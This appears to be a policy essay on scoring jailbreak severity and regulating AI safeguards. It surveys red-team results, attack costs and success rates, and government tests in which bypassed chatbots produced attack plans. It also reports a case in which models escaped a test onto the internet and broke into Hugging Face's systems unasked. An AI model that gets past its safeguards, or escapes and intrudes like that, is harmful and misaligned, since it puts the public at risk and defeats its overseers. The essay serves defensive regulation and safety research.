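A fixed minimum would be safer. For example, any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain could be rated at least CJS-3, whatever its other scores. Anyone who wanted a lower rating would have to contest the capability gain itself, which is the right thing to argue about. This would overrate a few obscure findings, but that seems acceptable for hacking. A scale for biological weapons would need such a rule even more, because one successful attack could cause a disaster.

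Discoverability has a different flaw. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, but the reporter can't know whether somebody else has found it too. An intelligence service, for example, won't announce a bypass it finds. A low score is reasonable when finding the jailbreak took months of rare expertise, but a score based only on one person's silence mostly reflects how well the report is being handled rather than how dangerous the jailbreak is.

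### If one weak model excuses the rest

Measuring capability gain against existing tools creates a loophole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in July two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be jailbroken for under $300. Suppose someone then finds a bypass in a third model that gives the same help with hacking as those two do once jailbroken. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, the new bypass adds no capability and is graded CJS-0.

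The excuse can even be circular. When two developers' models share a gap, each developer can point to the other's model and both get a zero, even though attackers would be worse off if both closed the gap.

Anthropic defines the baseline as tools that attackers can already get, such as scanners and "comparable publicly deployed resources". That wording leaves unclear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts. It would be better to exclude it and count only what rival models do with their safeguards working, plus open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. A technique that works on several models should get one score for all of them, measured against what attackers could do if none of those models had the gap. CNAS already wants the government to test each reported jailbreak on models across the industry, which would produce the evidence needed for that score.

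This stricter baseline would matter for models that share a real weakness, but it would not change how we interpret Amazon's finding, provided Anthropic is right that other public models did the same work without any bypass.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, the same gap in Fable 5 should score zero, even though the world has become more dangerous. So a low score for one model's gap doesn't mean the overall risk is low. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards would instead set a common floor for all developers.

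### What happened with software flaws

CVSS became the standard way to describe the severity of software flaws, and organisations then used it to decide which flaws to fix, which it does badly. An article in Resilient Cyber explains that a CVSS score describes a flaw's theoretical severity, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US government nevertheless set repair deadlines mainly by these scores for years. The article cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

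In November 2026, researchers used AI to find Java4Shell, a flaw that can let attackers run their own code on servers that host widely used Java programs. It sounds like Log4Shell, but Zorz (2026), in *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw*, reports that it is tricky to exploit and depends on the server having specific processors. Arntz (2026), in *Java4Shell*, calls it a critical flaw with a narrow reach. An administrator who saw only the word "critical" might fix it first and put off fixing a less striking flaw that criminals were already using.

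Security specialists responded by adding other information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based approach needs. A recent directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that accounts for a flaw's circumstances.

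Anthropic's scale partly avoids the old mistake. It includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which both affect how likely an attack is. It also includes capability gain, which takes into account what an attacker could do anyway, and CVSS has no comparable measure. But the scale still lacks an axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A regulator should ask about this separately, because a technique that criminals used yesterday is more urgent than an equally severe one that exists only in a researcher's notes.

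The four axes also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. The same jailbreak would have very different consequences in each. Organisations were supposed to adjust CVSS scores for their own circumstances, but most never did. There is no obvious reason to expect them to be more diligent with jailbreaks, so any rule that depends on each customer rescoring each jailbreak will probably fail.

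Regulators should not write the score into law as an automatic trigger. A rule such as "withdraw any model with a CJS-3 jailbreak" would be simple to enforce, but it would not account for how soon the developer can fix the gap or what users would lose. It would also turn every borderline score into a dispute over whether the product can stay on the market.

### Choosing a response

The mildest response is to repair the gap, but opinions differ on how hard that is. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Where they are right, a repair could take very little time, and a severe score alone would be a poor reason for a long shutdown.

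Widening the filter is quicker than a careful repair because the developer doesn't have to understand the technique in detail. It also blocks more honest users' requests, but this may be temporary. After Anthropic widened Fable 5's filters in June, programmers complained. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If so, a developer can start with a crude filter and refine it later.

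Identity checks let a developer treat strangers and known professionals differently. Anthropic blocks penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, because a tester's requests look the same as a criminal's. It plans to keep blocking them until it can better limit access to people it can trust. Checks would help defenders who can prove who they are, but would do little for a volunteer who maintains free software under a pseudonym. Criminals can also steal or buy an approved account.

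A developer can go further and restrict the whole model to approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or withdraw it. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak gives more people hacking abilities, governments could help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target. Protecting those systems may be the only response that still works after the technique has spread to open-weight models.

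An invented example shows why the response should depend on severity. Suppose withdrawing a model would cause its users 30 units of harm a day, while a wider filter would cause them 5 units and stop 90% of the misuse. The table gives the total daily harm for each choice while the developer works on a repair, with the lowest figure in bold.

| Daily misuse if nobody acts | Leave the gap open | Widen the filter | Withdraw the model |
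|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 5.1 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | **6** | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | **15** | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 105 | **30** |

Withdrawing the model over any gap is the wrong choice in the first three rows, and never withdrawing it is the wrong choice in the last. Filtering is best whenever the gap would do between about 6 and 250 units of harm a day. That range is wide, so a rough grade will often be good enough. Mistaking a gap of 10 for one of 100 doesn't change the response, but mistaking a gap of 1,000 for one of 1 loses 970 extra units every day until someone notices.

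The published proposals give little detail on which grade should lead to which response. Hayum wants stronger and faster action as the risk rises but gives no thresholds. Anthropic made a specific promise only for the most severe class, where it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks. A regulator also needs to know what the response will be before that point, when the jailbreak works but nobody has used it yet.

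### Who should do the scoring

A developer has the best access to its model and the strongest motive to grade its gaps leniently. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the grading instead. They would collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other models and assess its severity. These agencies can see classified evidence about what attackers are doing. They also answer to an administration that may be in a dispute with the developer, as it was in June. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a useful technique secret.

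Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. Anyone who passed an identity check could report a jailbreak there at any time. The clearinghouse would grade it against a standard rubric, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the developers a limited period to fix the gap before the finder could publish. The finder would get public credit and a payment funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

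Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It coordinates repairs among the affected companies and publishes advisories, so no one company can hide a finding. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

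Today's arrangements are much patchier. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's product, they found no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no acknowledgement. Anthropic's programme on chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks has a confidentiality agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's similar programme also has a confidentiality agreement. Someone who finds a technique that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

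Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they write that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page online in January 2026, offered a public form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. But the form gives the finder no assurance about how the company will grade the report or when it will act.

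Some of their proposals don't need a new institution. Developers could let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place, and let them tell governments and rival developers sooner. They could also publish their grading rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. This last measure looks the most worthwhile for the effort involved, because it takes little work, leaves the developer in charge of its product, and would reveal a habit of undergrading.

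The clearinghouse would create its own risks. A single store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a valuable target for spies. Funding from the developers could make the clearinghouse reluctant to offend them. A period of secrecy makes sense when it gives the developer time to fix the gap, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies already downloaded. The clearinghouse would have to either publish a method that will always work on those copies or keep it secret indefinitely.

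Scorers should also show that their scores are repeatable, which they could do by having several teams independently score the same 20 jailbreaks from the same evidence. If one team often scored a jailbreak CJS-1 and another scored it CJS-3, no regulator should base a shutdown on the score, however carefully the axes are worded.

Even a perfect scorer can grade only the gaps that people report. A model with no known jailbreaks after 20 hours of outside testing has a cleaner record than a model with five minor jailbreaks after 2,000 hours, but it may well be easier to break.

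## How hard it is to find a way past current safeguards

People who would tolerate a narrow gap tend to assume that serious gaps are rare and hard to find, and that a model with a low average attack success rate has few of them. Those who would block the model tend to assume that a determined team will find a serious gap whatever the average is. Several groups published test results in 2026 that help check both assumptions. The results seem to conflict, mostly because the people searching for gaps had very different skills and tools.

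### 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak

The defenders' best result came in January 2026, when Anthropic tested new safety classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not hacking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a single technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to six or seven. Seven would exceed FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, though FAR.AI grades answers differently.

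Anthropic's previous classifiers did worse. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries, and four of those attacks answered all eight questions. The rate of discovery therefore fell from about 19 per million queries to 5. But a single discovery is thin evidence of a lower rate. If the new system had been no better than the old one, testers would have expected to find three or four attacks in 198,000 attempts, and they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. (This treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed.)

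The bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version that Anthropic tested. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in it, using automated tools and substantial effort. So even if bounty hunters spend many hours without finding a universal jailbreak, experts may still find one.

A low average success rate for jailbreaks doesn't rule out an exploitable gap. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Someone still found a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on that version.

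### After UK AISI automated the search

In February 2026, UK AISI developed an automated method for finding jailbreaks in models whose parameters the attacker cannot see. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS concludes that the February method began a "new era of easier jailbreak discovery".

That may be right, but the public figures don't prove it. The January and April tests involved different companies, safeguards and searchers, so they aren't a before-and-after comparison. Experts with automated tools had beaten one version of Anthropic's classifiers by January. Six hours is also close to the seven hours Davies gives for some better-defended models, up from ten minutes half a year earlier.

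Davies's figures give both sides some support. The fortyfold increase in the time needed shows that work on safeguards makes systems harder to break, but testers still broke every system. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, and capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the large gains to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a smarter model will be harder to misuse.

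### What testers found in Fable 5

CNAS wrote that UK AISI developed a single-question jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak from any of its testers. Both statements are based on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and they are compatible because Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once.

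CNAS's summary leaves out that the extended jailbreak worked only sometimes and could not reliably get the model to finish a long task. Anthropic's claim of "no universal jailbreak" describes only the situation on launch day, when UK AISI was still testing and working on changes it thought might succeed. The single-question jailbreak may already have been universal under the looser definition in UK AISI's trends report, where a technique only has to work across a range of harmful request categories.

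UK AISI also warned against using the hours it reported to rank models. It had a short testing period and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so these figures don't show whether Fable 5 was easier or harder to break than GPT-5.5.

There is similar reason for caution about the 1,000 hours of bug hunting that Anthropic advertised. Anthropic estimates that people spent that long in a public contest attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked them.

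Anthropic tested three models with an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation and had up to 400 exchanges to complete each short hacking task. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker was the same each time, this is good evidence that Fable 5's new safeguards were much stronger.

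Other outside testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found a technique that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite its safeguards, and spent five days adapting it to the launch version of those safeguards. It then spent about five days trying UK AISI's February method and got some answers to single questions, but no universal jailbreak. So the UK AISI method does not quickly get past the safeguards on every well-defended model, at least when used by people who didn't invent it.

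Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none worked on single harmful questions about hacking. UK AISI got harmful answers to the same kind of question within hours, so a regulator who saw only the first result would not have known that the safeguards could be bypassed that quickly.

Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Classifiers that strong would stop most people who misuse models, but perhaps not an intelligence service. For a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level on its scale, which does not rule out less severe ones.

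### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. The techniques combine into over 100 million variants, of which the team drew 1,000 at random and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

FAR.AI first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half of a field's requests moved on to 24 new ones, and those that passed that round moved on to the full set of 72, where FAR.AI applied its 75% threshold.

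| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's choices were universal against Grok 4.5. For that model, at least, serious gaps were not rare or hard to find.

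The ranking is more reliable than the exact prices. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, but a real attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who runs a cheap screen of candidates and stops at the first reliable one, and they discounted near-copies. With this method, they estimated a price of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four fields where they had found a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the price in Grok's weakest field, hacking, but in the more careful model hacking is the most expensive of the four. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under both methods. All the prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit.

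The $14,000 figure is a minimum, and a larger test that also found nothing would have given a higher one. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work, so an attacker who searches the same way should expect to try more than 300 combinations. Even if the true cost were $14,000, a criminal group with a budget of $1 million could pay it about 70 times.

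FAR.AI probably also missed some universal jailbreaks. Its automated grader missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers counted as successful. If those errors were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and would not have counted as universal. In biology the grader missed a third, so even a perfect attack would have scored only 67%. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. But its failure to find any in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is still weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

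### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI used the same techniques to define a minimum standard. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Every attack in the standard already has a defence that other developers use in their products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need the most testing.

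This standard is a sensible minimum because a developer that fails it can't excuse the failure by saying that perfect safeguards are impossible, since its competitors have already stopped the same attacks. Passing means much less than failing, as FAR.AI says, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Developers could also tune their safeguards to the published list of techniques. The huge number of combinations makes that harder, and FAR.AI plans to update the list, but a regulator should still keep some test attacks secret.

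The standard also depends on the industry continuing to improve, because it rises as developers deploy better defences. If they all stopped investing in them, they could keep passing the standard while attackers got better.

### Different searches of the same models

Four models that passed FAR.AI's test also faced attackers who could adapt, with very different results.

| Model | FAR.AI's fixed attacks | Other searches |
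|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No universal jailbreak | UK AISI found one within six hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak | UK AISI found them in every round before the launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No universal jailbreak | Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of short hacking tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | UK AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but no reliable long tasks |

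The GPT-5.6 result comes from the security company Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's account of UK AISI's tests. Some of these jailbreaks took only hours to develop, and they worked for long hacking tasks. OpenAI fixed the ones that UK AISI reported before release, so FAR.AI tested a better-defended product. But UK AISI expected further searching to turn up similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

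The comparison for Opus 4.8 is looser because Anthropic's attacker could break each task into small pieces and take a different approach to each task, so completing 57% of the tasks didn't require one reusable technique. Opus 4.8 also had weaker safeguards against hacking than Fable 5. But a regulator who cares about completed attacks would still want to know the 57% figure, whether or not the attacker's method counted as a universal jailbreak.

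A low score on fixed attacks is a poor guide to what a skilled team can do, but a high score is more informative. For Grok and Gemini, random combinations worked best in nearly the same fields as the expert's choices, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert was mostly exploiting weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Although this covers only two models and ten model-field pairs, it suggests that a low-effort test can reliably identify badly defended models. Ranking the well-defended ones takes a more extensive search.

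### How small rates grow with repetition

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often single jailbreak attempts succeed. Gray Swan, which tests AI models and runs red-teaming contests, published results for two new models in November 2026. Among attempts to get help with chemical weapons, 1.4% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

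> Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

Attacks succeed about a quarter as often against Astra as against Neon, so an attacker needs about 50 tries for an even chance of success against Astra and 12 against Neon. Both models would almost certainly fail against someone willing to try several hundred times. For biological weapons, a single try succeeds 2.9% of the time against Astra and 6.2% against Neon. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 77% for Astra and 96% for Neon.

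Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though. Someone whose first 20 attempts failed may lack skill, or may be asking for something the safeguards block especially well. If one attacker in ten has a 14% chance per try and the other nine have no chance, the average is still 1.4%, but only about 10% of attackers will have succeeded after 50 tries, instead of the 51% the formula gives. Whenever attackers differ in skill, the formula overstates the share who get through.

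A contest Gray Swan ran in November shows how large this effect can be. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Participants sent an average of over 1,200 messages each, and practically anyone who sent that many would have succeeded if every message had had the same independent chance. Some of the others may have sent a few messages and given up, but skill was probably very uneven too.

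Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who notices what nearly worked has a better chance on the next try, and one who finds a reusable technique may have a chance close to 100% from then on. UK AISI's testers didn't get past GPT-5.5's safeguards by repeating attempts that each had the same small chance of success. The formula can therefore understate a skilled attacker's chance of success, even while it overstates most people's.

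### Bans and monitoring

The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban (an invented figure), an attacker who never gives up has a p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)) chance of succeeding before being banned. That is 22% against Astra and 55% against Neon, or 7% and 23% if the chance of a ban is 20% per failure. Without bans, the chance of success against either model would approach 100%.

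Bans work only if attackers can't easily get new accounts. With a 5% risk of a ban on each attempt, an attacker's chance of success against Astra rises from 22% with one account to 71% with five. A developer that makes new accounts hard to get may reduce risk more than one that halves the attacker's success rate per attempt, but tests of the model alone would not measure this benefit.

OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and an automated search for jailbreaks may well produce such a pattern because it has to send so many requests. But a patient group could spread its attempts over many accounts, or develop its technique on another company's model and use it on the target only once it works. Bans and monitoring have no effect on an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

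### What a regulator can learn from each measure

A success rate per attempt is most useful for estimating casual misuse, but a regulator also needs to know how often people try again and how quickly the developer bans them. Those figures come from the developer's records, so the regulator will have to require the developer to share them.

OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use would break its rules on harassment. This average-case measure gives little idea of how the model would fare against people trying to get past its safeguards, because most everyday users aren't trying to do so. OpenAI also reports a worst-case score against attackers who adapt during a conversation, but warns that those results are still provisional.

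Some averages help show whether safeguards get in the way of honest users, which jailbreak tests ignore. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, so a developer can't get a top score by blocking everything. But the index tests refusals against common attack techniques, and a high score would not have revealed UK AISI's jailbreaks.

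The time an expert team needs to get past the safeguards is the closest available measure of the worst case, and it can help a regulator decide how fast repairs must be. If a team can find a new universal jailbreak in six hours and the developer takes two weeks to fix each one, equally skilled attackers will have a working jailbreak most of the time. One team's time on one model is a noisy measure, so it would be better for the same team to try again after each repair. If the second search takes much longer than the first, the repair probably blocked more than the one technique the team reported.

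Testers who report finding no universal jailbreak should state how skilled they are, how long they searched, what tools they used, and whether they attacked the actual product. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro justify requiring better safeguards, because competitors already stop the same attacks. Its results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are not enough to tell the public that skilled attackers can't bypass those models' safeguards.

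## What a successful bypass adds to real harm

Getting past a model's safeguards doesn't always help attackers much. The evidence on how much it helps comes from government tests, real attacks and experiments with volunteers, and it differs between hacking and biological weapons.

### Four chatbots, four attack plans

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. All four produced a plan with specific targets and methods in under 12 hours. The requests set off safeguards every time, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. One platform locked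 the investigators' account only after giving them the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged the plans viable even though they contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that roads were in the wrong place in one case, and that in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

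The companies accepted GAO's general point but disputed some details. Anthropic did not deny that a determined tester can extract harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. All four said they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

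Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's cybersecurity audits, told reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were working on the problem. But GAO concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk.

The companies' best objection was that the test had no control group. Nobody gave a second team the same scenarios and only a search engine, so the test can't show how much the chatbot contributed to each plan. GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. That claim about uplift is plausible, but GAO measured availability, meaning whether someone could get the plans at all.

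Even if the time saving is real, its importance depends on what else an attack needs. Suppose an attacker would need 40 days to plan an attack and 60 days to buy materials, build a device and prepare. Cutting the planning to half a day would shorten the project from 100 days to about 60. The police would have less time to notice, but the change is much smaller than "hours instead of weeks" suggests. If the attacker can't build a device that works, a faster plan may add no harm.

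GAO also ran each test only once. Its four successes in four tests show that the safeguards could be bypassed, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

All four platforms stayed online after GAO released its findings on 18 November. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, promised hearings for early 2027 and called for a power to block the release of models without adequate safeguards. It is odd that the government forced Fable 5 offline in June over a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, exposed some minor software flaws, yet left these platforms online after the tests produced plans for mass-casualty bombings. GAO can't order a withdrawal, and by November the companies had replaced or updated much of what it tested. But the agencies that acted in June could have asked whether the same techniques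 still worked.

### What real attackers gained

The best-known case of misuse by a capable group is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions in each attack.

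The group needed a jailbreak that kept working through many stages of a hacking operation. A bypass that worked for only one coding task would probably not have been enough. The gap was narrow only in that it covered one field, and the group didn't need the jailbreak to work for chemistry or biology as well.

Claude seems to have mainly added speed and scale. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, and a state-backed team could have run the same attacks with more staff. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them. That is quick for an espionage case, but some victims had already lost data. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outside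 researchers complained that it included too little technical evidence for them to verify it.

Less skilled attackers have also done serious damage. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported Gambit Security's finding that someone had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Claude resisted some requests before complying. The attacks lasted about a month, so monitoring was much too slow to prevent the theft.

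The same month, Amazon described a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skill who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so the attacker got in without finding any new software flaws, and moved on when a target was better defended. AI let the attacker try this simple method in many places. Stronger logins would have stopped the attack, but closing one narrow gap in one model would have done little to prevent it, because the attacker mostly needed help with ordinary programming.

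By contrast, users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's model, according to a September 2026 company disclosure reported by ABC News. Chatbots have been more useful to individuals planning simpler violence. The man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS also reports that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and plans with a chatbot before attacking a school in May 2025. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan shootings.

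People like these may not need a jailbreak. The Taipei Times (2026) reports on a test in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. For this kind of harm, a model's ordinary behaviour matters at least as much as its worst bypass. Like GAO's test, this one had no control group, so it shows only that the help was available.

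Known cases are a biased sample because they leave out attackers nobody caught. The most careful groups are probably the most underrepresented, and those are the ones that worry defenders of a worst-case standard. But known cases show that capable attackers use commercial models when they can, even though they have other tools.

### Experiments with a control group

A controlled trial of uplift compares how well people do with a model against how well others do with only the internet. GAO's tests lacked this comparison. Anthropic ran a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, asking participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, which suggests that models can help a lot with planning.

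*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Roughly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

The results differ for laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then spent weeks in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

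The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished the workflow, too few to rule out that AI doubled or halved the chance of finishing.

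These results are consistent with each other if a novice's main obstacle in 2025 was a lack of practical skill, and no longer a lack of written answers. If so, a test that grades written answers will overstate what a bypass adds. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at working out from a photograph or a description why an experiment failed. We also can't infer much from the trial about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might gain more from expert advice.

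Trials with human hackers have been less informative. Meta asked 62 employees to attack practice systems with and without its Llama 3 model, and reported in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024) that the model gave them no statistically significant benefit. Models have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

The design is also becoming less useful for studying hacking. When models could only advise, it made sense to measure how much they helped a person. Now a model can carry out much of an attack alone, so testers can measure how far it gets. UK AISI tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

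Accidents also provide some evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had found and exploited an unknown flaw during a test, escaped onto the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (PYMNTS, *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*). No attacker had asked them to do this. If a bypass gave an attacker full use of such abilities, the uplift could be large, at least for anyone without a team of expert hackers.

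### Why hacking and biology differ

A modest improvement on each step of a long attack can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed, because the attack fails if any essential step fails. If an attack has 32 essential steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 72% of the time.

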